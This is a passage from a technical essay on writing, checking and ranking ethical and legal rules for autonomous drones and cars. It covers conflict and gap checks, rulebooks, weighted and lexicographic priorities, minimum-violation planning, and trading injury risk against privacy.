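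ASPEN's list of harms exposed a different kind of fault, a harm that no rule prevented. The drone could delete pictures without informing its keeper within five minutes. The stakeholders added one rule to inform the keeper and another to log the deletion. For the logging rule, they also had to define a new event.

### Seventeen rules reduced to nine

For the firefighting drone, Getir Yaman and colleagues added four sample rules of their own to the experts' 13. The pairwise tool reported 8 conflicting pairs and 22 redundant pairs among the 17 rules. The experts confirmed that every reported pair was a real problem.

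Because the drone has few functions, several experts had written similar rules, which led to many redundancies. The experts removed five rules and combined or reorganised others. To resolve the conflicts, they removed two more, split one rule in two and made the names of events and measures consistent. Nine rules remained.

Removing a rule to end a conflict can open a gap. GSSI Robotics' code for the same drone includes RuleA and all four sample rules, but runs only RuleA and Rule 4. Comments in the code mark Rules 1 and 2 as redundant and note the conflict between RuleA and Rule 3. Switching off Rule 3 ends that conflict. But the code also switches off both Rule 1 and Rule 2, which are redundant only with each other, so above 35 °C nothing requires the drone to warn a person it is filming. After each repair, the designer should run all the checks again, including the one for insufficiency.

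The experts also needed help understanding the results. FDR reports a conflict as a bare list of events, measures and tocks. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) describes a tool that gives these lists to a language model, which explains each problem in plain English and suggests two repairs. In a small trial, two groups of experts each had 25 minutes to correct a set of four faulty rules. With the model's help, both groups fixed all four, one of them in half the time. Without it, each group fixed two in a different rule set. Two groups are too few to measure the benefit precisely, but the help seems useful. The experts still have to judge each suggestion, because a repair can be logically valid but favour the wrong norm, as R4b did.

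Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, shortened that tool's reports by showing only the measures relevant to a fault. All four people who tried the new version resolved problems faster than with the old one. The new version was less helpful for ASPEN's gaps, where it listed nine possibly relevant rules, of which one tester used one and another used four.

### Why long deadlines slow the pairwise check

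Getir Yaman and colleagues timed their checks on rules for a robot that helps people dress. They made sets of 5, 10, 15 and 21 rules, which contained 5, 12, 32 and 49 pairs of rules that shared an event. They then repeated the checks on a server with two terabytes of memory, with every deadline two, four and eight times as long.

| Deadlines | Time for the conflict and redundancy checks |
|---|---|
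| As written | Up to 38 minutes |
| Doubled | Up to 92 minutes |
| Four times as long | Up to 5 hours 19 minutes |
| Eight times as long | Up to 41 minutes for the three smaller sets; the 21-rule set did not finish within 6 hours |

Most of the growth came from the redundancy check, which has to compare two processes instead of searching one for deadlocks.

Longer deadlines make the model larger because each second is a separate tock. A two-second deadline takes 2 tocks, and Rule 3's five-minute ban takes 300. The measures can change at each tock, so each extra second adds states for every combination of their values. With `personNearby` and a whole-number temperature from −5 to 50 °C, there are 2 × 56 = 112 combinations.

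Getir Yaman and colleagues suggest using the largest unit that divides both deadlines as the tock. For RuleA and Rule 3, that unit is one minute, which reduces 300 tocks to 5. The reduction is smaller for Rules 2 and 3, where the largest common unit is two seconds and 150 tocks remain. A designer can also simplify the measures. RuleA and Rule 4 depend only on whether the temperature is below 25 °C, between 25 and 35 °C, or above 35 °C, so replacing exact temperatures with these three bands reduces the 112 combinations to 6.

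LEGOS-SLEEC took less than a minute for each of its nine systems on an ordinary laptop. The two sets of timings can't be compared directly because they come from different rules and different questions. LEGOS-SLEEC treats a deadline as a number in an inequality, so a longer deadline does not add a state for every second. This makes it the better tool to try first for rule sets with deadlines of hours or days. Even the slower checks are practical before a drone enters service, especially since a team can check different pairs on different computers.

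### Obeying every rule in a way nobody intended

Suppose the firefighting drone's camera starts on a 20 °C day with someone nearby, and the alarm has not sounded recently. Rule 2 requires the alarm within two seconds. Rule 4 requires the drone to go home. Rule 3 forbids going home for five minutes after an alarm. These demands look incompatible, but the drone can satisfy all three by leaving first:

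| Time | What the drone does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Starts filming and immediately heads for home | Obeys Rule 4 |
| 1 s | Sounds the alarm | Obeys Rule 2 and triggers Rule 3 |
| 1–301 s | Keeps flying home | Obeys Rule 3, which forbids only a new `GoHome` event |

This works because `GoHome` is an instantaneous event that marks the start of the return, so Rule 3 can stop the drone from setting off but cannot reverse a return that has already begun. Leaving first is the only order that works under the published definitions of both methods. LEGOS-SLEEC treats a response with no time limit as due at once, so the drone must leave immediately. In tock-CSP, Rule 4 blocks the alarm until the drone has started home.

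The person being filmed gets a warning from a drone that is already leaving. The drone then flies towards its operators with the alarm sounding, which Rule 3 was meant to prevent.

The two methods give different results if the alarm has sounded in the previous five minutes. In LEGOS-SLEEC, Rule 4 requires the drone to leave at once and Rule 3 forbids it, so the rules conflict. In tock-CSP, Rule 4 has no deadline, so the drone can wait and the check finds no conflict. Writing an explicit deadline into every response removes this difference.

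An insufficiency check would detect the problem if someone listed "the drone sounds its alarm within five minutes of starting home" as a harm. The designer could then forbid the alarm during that time. The problem would then appear as a conflict in LEGOS-SLEEC, because the drone would have to leave at once and sound the alarm within two seconds, but could not do both. The stakeholders would have to decide whether it matters more to warn the person or to leave.

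ASPEN's merged rule, R4bb, has a similar loophole. In LEGOS-SLEEC, a ban with no time limit applies only at the moment of the trigger. Read literally, R4bb bans take-off with a low battery only at the instant the drone starts preparing, so the drone could take off a second later. One of ASPEN's listed harms exposes this gap, because in it the drone takes off with a low battery and does not ground itself within five minutes. No rule prevents this, since the published rules ground the drone only for damage or dangerous flying conditions. A second rule that grounds the drone if its battery is low at take-off would close the gap.

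In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) point out that checks on rules leave the stakeholders' intentions implicit. They record the goals first, along with the value behind each one, and generate the rules from them. For Rule 3, a designer would record that the drone must not approach its operators with the alarm sounding. The designer could also have the solver produce several runs that obey every rule and show them to the stakeholders. An operator who saw the drone arriving home with its alarm on would recognise the mistake without reading any logic.

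## Ranking the constraints

Rewording can remove conflicts caused by careless rules, but not those caused by the situation. Suppose the authorities close the airspace over the warehouse for a crewed water bomber while the firefighting drone is already inside it. The quickest way out crosses a busy square, where the drone would film people without a warning. A longer way out avoids the square but keeps the drone in closed airspace for another 40 seconds. Someone has to decide beforehand which route is worse.

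### Four ways to rank

| Method | What the designer specifies | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeaters | Exceptions inside each rule | Stakeholders can read and approve each case | They give no answer in cases that nobody foresaw |
| Total order | One list of all the rules | It settles a conflict between any two rules | A tiny breach of a high rule outweighs a huge breach of a lower one |
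| Partial order | Only the priorities that people can justify | Nobody has to invent a priority | It may leave the drone with several options and no way to choose |
| Weights | A number for each rule | The amount at stake on each side counts | The numbers are hard to justify, and many small breaches can outweigh a grave one |

Defeaters become harder to manage as the rule set grows, because each pair of rules may need different exceptions in different circumstances. A sensible designer writes defeaters for the common cases and uses one of the other methods for the rest.

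### Worst violation first

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes Ethan, an experimental program for an uncrewed aircraft. Ethan normally follows plans that obey the Rules of the Air. If it has no such plan, or has tried one without success, it requests new plans from a route planner. The planner labels each plan with the "ethical concerns" it might violate, such as "do not collide with people". These concerns are soft constraints, each with a numerical rank, and a higher number means a worse violation.

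Let S₁ and S₂ be the sets of concerns that plans p₁ and p₂ violate. Plan p₁ is more ethical than p₂ if either of these conditions holds:

1. S₂ contains a concern that ranks higher than every concern in S₁.
2. At some rank, S₁ contains fewer concerns than S₂, and the two sets match one for one at every higher rank.

Two plans are equally ethical if neither is more ethical than the other. (Condition 1 as printed compares S₂ with itself, which no plan could satisfy, so the second set must be S₁.) In effect, Ethan compares the worst violations first and then counts violations from the top rank down.

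In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site. The planner offers three places:

| Landing place | What landing there might violate | Ranks | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure, objects on the ground, the 500-foot rule, own aircraft | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10 |
| Field with people | People, the 500-foot rule | 5, 2 | 7 |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure, the 500-foot rule | 4, 2 | 6 |

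Ethan chooses the road. Landing in the field with people would cause the worst violation, at rank 5. The road and the power lines tie at rank 4, but landing among the power lines would also violate a concern of rank 3.

If the road were not an option, Ethan would choose the power lines, because their worst violation is ranked 4 and the worst for the field with people is ranked 5. A program that added up the ranks would choose the field, because its total is 7 and the power lines' total is 10. Both methods choose the road when it is available, so a test with the original three options would not reveal the difference.

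In another scenario, an aircraft approaches head-on. Ethan turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the aircraft follows. Ethan then turns left, which breaks only the turn-right rule (rank 2), and the aircraft follows again. Ethan excludes plans it has already tried, which leaves returning to base (rank 4) or an emergency landing (ranks 4, 3 and 2). It returns to base.

Ethan records whether a plan might violate a concern, but not how badly. A field with one person in it and a field with fifty would get the same scores, 5 and 2.

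### A ranking numbered backwards

In the third scenario, the drone's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A crewed aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and a member of staff has strayed onto the right-hand side. The paper's text ranks damage to the drone as 1, airport hardware as 2, people as 3 and the crewed aircraft as 4. The printed code has these numbers in reverse.

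| Action | Ranks in the text | Ranks in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left into the lights | 1, 2 | 4, 3 |
| Turn right towards the person | 1, 3 | 4, 2 |
| Continue towards the crewed aircraft | 4 | 1 |

With the ranks in the text, Ethan turns left, as Dennis and colleagues report. If a programmer copied the printed code and applied the paper's definition, the drone would continue straight towards the crewed aircraft. The code for the head-on scenario uses the same numbering as the text, so the reversed numbering is probably a mistake in one listing.

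A reviewer has to catch a reversed ranking, because the software will follow it as reliably as a correct one. Model checking may not catch it either, because the method, as used in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), establishes that the agent picks the most ethical plan according to the policy it has been given. A simple precaution is to test every ranking on a few cases with obvious answers. Another is to write the order in words, such as "people before property", in the rule file and let the software assign the numbers.

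### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents a more general method, developed for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. The method accounts for how badly an outcome breaks each rule and does not require a complete ranking of the rules.

In a rulebook, each rule r is a violation metric, and r(x) measures how badly outcome x violates the rule. A *preorder* ranks the rules. Every rule ranks at least as high as itself, and if A ranks at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. One rule can outrank another, the two can rank equally, or they can be unranked relative to each other.

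The preorder on rules produces an order on outcomes. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if this holds:

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

In other words, x may do worse on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. If the rules have a total order, this is the lexicographic comparison. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), which extends the method to uncertain outcomes, notes that ordinary weighting corresponds to giving every rule the same rank.

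Censi and colleagues do not treat any outcome as infeasible, because a vehicle still has to choose when all its options are bad. A drone's designer can use hard constraints to screen out options first. But if every option breaks a hard constraint, for example when the airspace closes around the drone, the designer needs a way to find the least bad one.

### A small rulebook for the firefighting drone

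A rulebook for the closed-airspace case could have four rules:

- **Injury:** the energy of any impact with people, in joules. Censi and colleagues suggest a similar metric for cars.
- **Airspace:** seconds spent in closed airspace.
- **Privacy:** person-seconds of filming recognisable people without a warning.
- **Mission:** minutes without video of the fire.

Injury ranks highest and mission lowest. Airspace and privacy come between them, with no ranking between the two, because the legal maxims do not rank aviation law against data protection law. Suppose the water bomber is more than ten minutes away and the drone has four options:

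| Option | Injury | Airspace | Privacy | Mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave across the square | 0 | 20 | 300 | 5 |
| Leave behind the warehouse | 0 | 60 | 0 | 6 |
| Stay for ten minutes | 0 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Land at once in a crowded car park | 15 | 5 | 0 | 30 |

Landing is the worst option because it is the only one that hurts anyone. Leaving by the route behind the warehouse is better than staying because it does better on airspace, which outranks the mission. But the rulebook does not rank that route against the one by the square. The square route is better for airspace but worse for privacy, and no higher rule distinguishes the two routes.

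Developers can settle such cases with three operations that Censi and colleagues define:

| Operation | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Priority refinement | Adds a priority between rules that had none | Rank airspace above privacy |
| Rule aggregation | Combines rules of equal rank into one, for example by a weighted sum | Count 10 person-seconds of filming as one second in closed airspace |
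| Rule augmentation | Adds a new rule below all the others | Put a noise rule below the mission |

The drone crosses the square if airspace outranks privacy, and leaves by flying behind the warehouse if privacy ranks higher. But ranking privacy higher also makes staying better than crossing the square, so the drone would stay in closed airspace for ten minutes to avoid filming 30 people for ten seconds each, which few aviation authorities would accept.

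Aggregation avoids this extreme. The developer gives the two rules equal rank and chooses an exchange rate between them. At 10 person-seconds to one second of airspace, the square scores 20 + 30 = 50 and the route behind the warehouse scores 60, so the drone crosses the square. At 5 to one, the square scores 80, so the drone goes behind the warehouse. The two routes tie at 7.5 to one.

Censi and colleagues prove that these operations never reverse a preference established by the original rulebook. Adding a new rule anywhere except at the bottom can reverse one. If a noise rule were added at the top, for example, the drone might land on people to shorten a noisy flight.

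### What weights can and cannot do

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, used weights for a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with four norms:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep the rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Avoid damage to the robot | 200 |
| Do not injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

The robot may suspend a norm, but each time step of suspension adds a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The software multiplies each penalty by 0.99 for every time step of delay, so later penalties count for less. The robot searches for the behaviour with the lowest expected total penalty.

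In one test there is broken glass on the floor, and a person has a one-in-eight chance of walking in at each step. Ignoring the glass for a single step costs at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. Vacuuming it up damages the robot and costs 200, so the robot vacuums. In another test, the robot can warn the person, who may be on the phone. Warning them and then leaving the glass where it is costs:

5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 103.96

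This is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and leaves the glass on the floor permanently.

That choice depends heavily on the discount factor of 0.99, which limits the total penalty for an endless breach of the cleaning norm to 100. Raising the factor to 0.999 would increase the penalty to 1,000, and the robot would vacuum up the glass. An engineer might set this number for computational convenience without realising that doing so settles an ethical question. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting future wrongs is debatable and that the computation grows exponentially with the number of norms.

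Weights also imply exchange rates. If a drone's designer gave an injury a weight of 1,000,000 and each second of filming a recognisable person without warning a weight of 1, filming 10,000 such people for 100 seconds would count as much as injuring someone. A supporter of strict ranking would say that no amount of filming justifies hurting a person, while a supporter of weights could reply that a bruise is less serious than a gross intrusion on thousands of people. The disagreement comes partly from treating "injury" as one rule. A designer could rank serious injury at the top and weigh minor injury against privacy further down.

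Strict ranking also has a practical problem, because exact ties are rare when violations are measured precisely. The highest-ranked rule that any option breaks therefore usually decides the choice. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) compare an option with violations of 3.005 and 100 on two ranked rules to one with violations of 3.006 and 2. A lexicographic order picks the first option because it is 0.001 better on the higher-ranked rule, even though it does far worse on the other.

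Their solution is to sort each rule's violations into bands and treat everything within a band as equal. This also lets weights reproduce a strict ranking exactly. Suppose each of the drone's four rules has bands numbered 0 to 3, and airspace outranks privacy. The score is then:

64 × injury + 16 × airspace + 4 × privacy + mission

The worst possible result on the lower three rules is 48 + 12 + 3 = 63, which is still less than one band of injury, so lower-ranked breaches can never add up to a higher-ranked one. Without bands, a set of weights may not guarantee this. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) uses weights that move further apart as a parameter grows. For any two given options, a large enough parameter value gives the strict ranking, but a different pair may need a larger value.

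The boundaries between bands also need an ethical justification, because moving one can change the drone's choice even when the ranking of the constraints stays the same. Suppose filming scores 2 on the square route, and a five- or six-minute loss of video scores 1. If the first airspace band ends at 30 seconds, the square route scores 16 + 8 + 1 = 25 and the route behind the warehouse scores 32 + 1 = 33, so the drone chooses the square. If the band ends at 60 seconds, the route behind the warehouse scores 16 + 1 = 17 and the drone chooses it instead.

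### Planning for the least violation

Minimum-violation planning applies these ideas to whole routes. The software looks for a route that obeys every rule. If there isn't one, it finds the route that breaks the rules least according to the ranking.

Bharadwaj, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, in *Minimum-Violation Traffic Management for Urban Air Mobility* (2021), applied it to air traffic over a city. Each regional controller decides when to approve requests to land, take off or pass through. Every request has a timer that stands for the remaining fuel. The rules have two levels:

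1. Never let a request's timer run out.
2. Do not exceed a landing site's capacity, do not let too many vehicles into the region, and do not land a vehicle at a site it did not request.

The software minimises violations at level 1 before it considers level 2, and uses weights only within a level. It measures a violation by how many time steps it would have to delete from the record for the rule to hold. Controllers can pass a request to a neighbour that can handle it while violating the rules less.

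In a simulation with six regions and ten requests, four rounds of these exchanges reduced the level-1 violation from 11 to 0, while the level-2 violation stayed at 2. The software therefore protected the fuel reserves but still broke some lower rules. In a larger test, planning further ahead reduced the lower-level violations but took much longer:

| Requests planned together | Total level-2 violation | Average computing time per batch, per controller |
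|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71 | 6.6 seconds |
| 10 | 63 | 32.5 seconds |
| 15 | 56 | 161.9 seconds |

Bharadwaj and colleagues cite section 107.21, the US emergency exception, as a legal basis for breaking rules in this way. The exception is a weak basis for routine planning, because a crowded landing site that the software predicted ten minutes earlier may not count as an emergency requiring immediate action.

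Halder and colleagues ranked 12 rules for self-driving cars, from collision avoidance down to keeping to a schedule, and tested their banded method in 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. The calculation took 0.38 seconds on average. The usual method, which optimises one rule at a time and then holds its value fixed, took 4.9 seconds and failed to find a solution in 51.3% of scenarios.

Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, describe a controller that plans in a median of 28 milliseconds, fast enough to replan ten times a second. They achieved this speed by replacing the strict ranking with weights on four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. They state that the weights bias the car towards the higher tiers but do not guarantee that those tiers take priority.

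One reason is that the penalty grows with the square of the violation, so a very small safety violation adds almost no penalty. If safety has a weight of 100 million and efficiency a weight of 1, a safety violation of 0.0001 adds the same penalty as an efficiency violation of 1. In 150 simulated scenarios, the car complied with 16 safety and regulatory rules almost as well on average as a replay of the human driver's route. But compliance fell by 2.3 percentage points for the speed limit and by 2.1 and 2.9 points for two rules about staying on suitable surfaces.

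Both teams measured these times on powerful workstations, and a drone's onboard computer would be slower. A drone also moves in three dimensions, although it usually has fewer vehicles to avoid than a car at a junction.

Partial orders are harder to compute, because the number of options that no other option beats can grow exponentially. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn, 2026) reduces the work by accepting near-ties, which makes its search over 100 times faster than exact methods. The tolerance needs to be set carefully, because in one of the paper's examples an outcome with violations of 1.9, 2 and 2 counts as an acceptable substitute for one with 1, 1 and 1. The search also returns a set of routes. An operator could choose from the set before take-off, but a drone deciding alone in flight needs a further rule for choosing one.

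### Ross's duties and values without a common scale

W. D. Ross, whose list of duties Townsend and colleagues use, rejected the assumption behind a standing priority order, that someone can say which duty matters more before knowing the details of the case. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross described duties such as keeping promises and not harming others as *prima facie* duties. Each one binds unless a weightier duty conflicts with it, and which is weightier depends on the circumstances. For example, a person should break a promise to meet a friend if accident victims need help, but should not break a serious promise in order to do someone a trivial favour. Ross did think the duty not to harm is generally stricter than the duty to do good.

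Ross's view relies on a person's judgement in each case, so people have to do much of the weighing for a drone in advance, as they do with proportionality. They could judge many specific cases, and the designer could then choose bands and exceptions that reproduce their answers. If their answers do not fit any ranking, the designer should not impose one on that part of the rules.

For Ross, overriding a duty also creates new duties. Someone who breaks a promise for a good reason still owes the other person an explanation or some compensation. A ranking alone does not produce these duties, so the designer has to write them separately, as contrary-to-duty obligations.

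Some philosophers go further and argue that certain values are *incommensurable*, meaning that they cannot be measured on a common scale. Weights require such a scale. A lexicographic order works without one but still assumes that one value always comes first. A partial order can leave such values unranked.

Leaving two options unranked is different from calling them equal. If they were equal, a slight improvement to one would make it the better option. If the drone could cross the square in 19 seconds instead of 20, that would be better than the original crossing, but the rulebook still would not rank it against the route behind the warehouse. Many people likewise feel that a small improvement to one option doesn't settle a hard choice.

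Unranked options can cause trouble when a drone keeps replanning. It might start across the square (20 seconds in closed airspace), switch to the route behind the warehouse, and then switch back when the crossing would take 25 seconds in total. Neither switch is to an option ranked worse in the rulebook, yet the result is worse than if the drone had kept to its first plan. One remedy is to let it change plans only when the new plan is strictly better.

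### One ranking for every situation

Even Dennis and colleagues did not use one ranking throughout. In their general list, damage to property is less serious than damage to the aircraft, but in the brake-failure scenario they rank damage to airport hardware as more serious, perhaps because other pilots need the runway lights.

Ethan has a separate ranking for each phase of flight because the same movement can have different consequences in different phases. Moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but not when it is high in the air. The firefighting drone could also rank privacy above the mission on a routine patrol and below it during a confirmed fire. It would then depend on its fire detector to switch rankings, so a false alarm on a hot afternoon could remove people's privacy protection, as it does under Rule 4.

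Situations can also overlap. Suppose the ranking for fires treats losing sight of the flames as worse than damaging the drone, and the ranking for schools treats filming children as worse than damaging the drone. Both rankings apply at a burning school, but neither compares losing sight of the flames with filming children. Dennis and colleagues recognise this problem and leave it to future work. Comparing rank numbers across the two lists would be unsafe, because a 2 in one list need not be as serious as a 2 in the other. The designer should look for plausible overlaps in advance and ask the stakeholders to rank the missing pairs.

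### Who sets the ranking

Ethan chooses between plans using concerns that people have selected and ranked. For the flight scenarios, Dennis and colleagues consulted a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. That is reasonable for a prototype, but a drone in service needs a ranking set by people with the authority to do so, including some who can represent those under the flight path.

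Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability after public debate, and that manufacturers should be free to decide the details. nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules at the time, but Censi and colleagues estimate that fully covering the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They consider only the place of human safety at the top to be beyond discussion.

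One of their experiments shows why the choice of ranking should not be left to a manufacturer. A car travelling at 9.5 metres per second suddenly detects two vehicles about 12 metres ahead and cannot stop in time. If the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to brake and hits the other vehicle more slowly. If the rulebook ranks collisions that are the car's own fault as worse, the car stays in its lane and collides at a higher speed with a vehicle driving the wrong way. The second ranking protects the manufacturer from liability but makes the crash more severe. A drone manufacturer could choose a similar ranking without disclosing it.

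A regulator could publish a short partial rulebook with injury at the top, and each manufacturer could apply the refinement operations to it without reversing the regulator's priorities. The warehouse company would settle the balance between privacy and the mission in its data protection impact assessment, after consulting the fire brigade and local residents.

Consultation may not produce a ranking. Suppose three groups give these answers:

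| Group | Most important | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation lawyers | Airspace | Privacy | Mission |
| Fire brigade | Mission | Airspace | Privacy |
| Residents | Privacy | Mission | Airspace |

Two groups out of three rank airspace above privacy, two rank privacy above the mission, and two rank the mission above airspace. The majority ranking is therefore circular, a result known as Condorcet's paradox. If a developer entered all three majority preferences in a rulebook, the rules would rank equally, which none of the groups wanted. The groups would do better to discuss specific cases, such as the two ways out of the closed airspace, and the company would have to decide any cases they couldn't settle.

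The regulator would also have to define the metrics, because a manufacturer could otherwise change who gets hurt by switching metrics, without changing the ranking. For example, a falling drone might have to hit either one person with 40 joules or two people with 15 joules each. An injury rule that minimizes total energy would make it hit the two people, since 30 joules is less than 40, while a rule that minimizes the number of people hit would make it hit the one person.

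## Weighing a small risk of injury against a certain loss of privacy

In the closed-airspace example, three of the drone's four options scored 0 for injury. No real flight should score 0, because a motor can fail anywhere. Once the scores include probabilities, the rule "safety before privacy" requires far more than most people who agree with it intend.

Suppose the firefighting drone patrols a neighbourhood for smoke with its video camera on and can take two routes. One follows a road, which is slightly more dangerous because a falling drone could cause a car crash. Nobody there is recognisable on video, since everyone is inside a vehicle. The figures are assumptions.

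| | Over gardens | Over the road |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of injuring someone | 2 in a million | 3 in a million |
| Filming without a warning | 600 person-seconds (20 people for 30 seconds each) | 0 |

### Why a strict order ignores privacy

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every flight carries some chance of injuring someone.
2. Two routes almost never carry exactly the same chance.
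3. Under a strict order, the drone must take the route with the lower chance of injury, however small the difference and however much more that route intrudes on people.
4. Privacy therefore affects the choice only when the chances are exactly equal, which almost never happens.

The drone flies over the gardens. Across a million flights, this would prevent about one injury but add 600 million person-seconds of filming, equivalent to filming one person for 19 years. The drone would also never patrol unless its patrols prevented more injuries than they caused, because staying on the ground is safer than either route.

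The third premise is the questionable one, because someone can believe that no amount of filming justifies injuring a person without believing the same about a one-in-a-million *chance* of injury.

Philosophers have debated this step in connection with absolute moral duties. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, considered a skier who endangers several people, perhaps without meaning to. If killing an unintentional threat is absolutely wrong, how sure must a rescuer be that the skier is acting deliberately before shooting? Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the problem to any theory in which one consideration always outranks another, and finds three possible attitudes to risk:

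- **Zero tolerance:** any chance of breaking the higher duty outweighs everything below it. This is the strict order that sends the drone over the gardens.
- **Maximal tolerance:** the higher duty is absolute only when a breach is certain. No flight is certain to injure anyone, so the absolute priority would never apply.
- **A threshold:** the duty is absolute above some probability, and other considerations can outweigh it below that.

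Huemer objects that, under a threshold, two acceptable actions can add up to an unacceptable one. With a threshold of 5 in a million, each of two flights over the road is acceptable on its own, but together they carry a risk of almost 6 in a million.

A defender of absolute duties might answer that these duties forbid only *intentional* harm. Huemer replies that the problem still arises when someone deliberately harms a person who may or may not be innocent. Limiting a drone's strict safety rule to intentional harm would also exempt accidents, which the rule is meant to prevent.

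### Four replies on the same numbers

| Reply | The drone takes the road if | It takes the gardens if |
|---|---|---|
| Treat safety as satisfied below an accepted risk | The accepted risk is at least 3 in a million | It is lower |
| Give injury a finite weight | An injury counts for less than 600 million person-seconds | It counts for more |
| Treat small differences in risk as ties | Differences of 1 in a million count as ties | They do not |
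| Limit the expected injuries over 1,000 flights | The limit is at least 0.003, for every flight | The limit is 0.002, for every flight |

An accepted risk is easy to write into a rule, but the drone then ignores all risk below that level. If the level is 5 in a million, both routes pass and the drone chooses between them on privacy alone. It would choose a route with a risk of 4.9 in a million over one with a risk of 0.1 in a million to spare one person a single second of filming, which is as extreme as the strict order. If wind raised the risks of the two routes to 6 and 7 in a million, the drone would apply the strict order again and go back to the gardens.

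The accepted level also has to cover the total risk from all causes. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, criticises theories that ignore possibilities below a probability threshold, because the result depends on how one divides the possibilities. If the drone ignores anything less likely than 2.5 in a million, it counts the road's risk of 3 in a million. But if an engineer splits that risk into motor failure, battery failure and bird strike, at 1 in a million each, the drone ignores all of it.

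A limit on the risk of each flight also does not restrict the number of flights. A company that makes 200,000 flights a year over roads should expect 0.6 injuries a year and has a 45% chance of causing at least one, even though every flight meets the limit.

**Finite weights** avoid this. In Huemer's preferred solution, a breach that is certain to happen has weight W, and a breach with probability p has weight p × W. The road adds 0.000001 × W and the gardens add 600, so the two are equal when W is 600 million. Over a thousand flights, both totals are a thousand times larger, so the choice does not depend on how anyone groups the flights. The drawback is that enough filming can outweigh even an injury that is certain to happen.

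Lazar (2019) argues that absolutism can answer its critics with orthodox expected utility theory, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. One way to attempt this is to cap the total harm that filming can do. Let an injury count as 1 unit of harm, and let V person-seconds of filming count as 0.9 × V / (V + 100 million) units. No amount of filming then outweighs a certain injury. On a single flight, filming the gardens does 0.0000054 units of harm and the road's extra risk adds an expected 0.000001, so the drone takes the road. Over a million flights, however, the filming does 0.77 units of harm and the extra risk adds an expected 1, so the drone flies over the gardens. The answer again depends on whether we judge one flight or the whole programme.

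Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* also defends theories with moral constraints. It distinguishes types of these theories that critics had conflated, and proves possibility and impossibility results about them.

Treating small differences in risk as ties can make the drone's preferences circular. For example, a third route over a park might have a risk of 1 in a million and 2,000 person-seconds of filming. If risk differences of up to 1.5 in a million count as ties, the drone ranks the road above the gardens and the gardens above the park, both on privacy. But it ranks the park above the road on safety, because their risks differ by 2 in a million. Fixed bands, like those in the closed-airspace example, prevent this circularity, but their boundaries still affect the choice.

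A limit on the whole operation allows a compromise. If the limit is 0.0025 expected injuries over 1,000 flights, the drone can take the road route on 500 of them. The company should save those flights for sunny days, when more people are in their gardens.

Huemer raises two difficulties for fixed limits on total risk. First, they eventually forbid any large enough activity, however careful. A court system that convicts only on overwhelming evidence will still punish some innocent people if it holds millions of trials. Second, someone has to decide whose risks count. If the drone's limit includes other operators' flights, a competitor could use up the limit and ground the drone. If the limit covers only one company, the owners can double their allowance by splitting the company in two. Limiting the *average* risk per flight solves both problems, but lets the number of injuries grow with the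 number of flights.

The rules could instead limit the risk to each individual, but this can favour routes that expose many more people to a slightly smaller risk. Suppose nobody may face a risk of injury above 1 in a million. A route that puts one gardener at a risk of 1.1 in a million breaks the limit, while a route that puts each of 1,000 people at a fair at a risk of 0.9 in a million does not, even though it would cause about 800 times as many injuries on average. In Huemer's example, a soldier under a similar limit may not take a 10.1% risk of killing one innocent person, but may destroy one of ten cities chosen at random, because each resident faces only a 10% risk.

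The replies work better together. A designer could forbid any flight with a risk above 5 in a million, treat one injury as equal to 100 million person-seconds of filming for flights below that level, and cap the fleet's average risk. As long as the fleet stayed under its cap, the drone would fly over the road on a sunny afternoon and over the gardens in the rain, when filming there fell below 100 person-seconds.

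### Risk-aware rulebooks

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, adds an accepted risk to each rule in a rulebook, the partly ordered set of violation metrics described earlier. Each rule r scores a planned trajectory τ as follows:

r_risk(τ) = max(ρ(r_τ) − γ, 0)

Here r_τ is the violation, which varies with what happens in the surroundings. The risk measure ρ turns the violation's possible values into one score, and γ is the highest acceptable score. The planner compares these scores using the rulebook's usual priorities. Each trajectory has one fixed score per rule, so circular preferences cannot arise.

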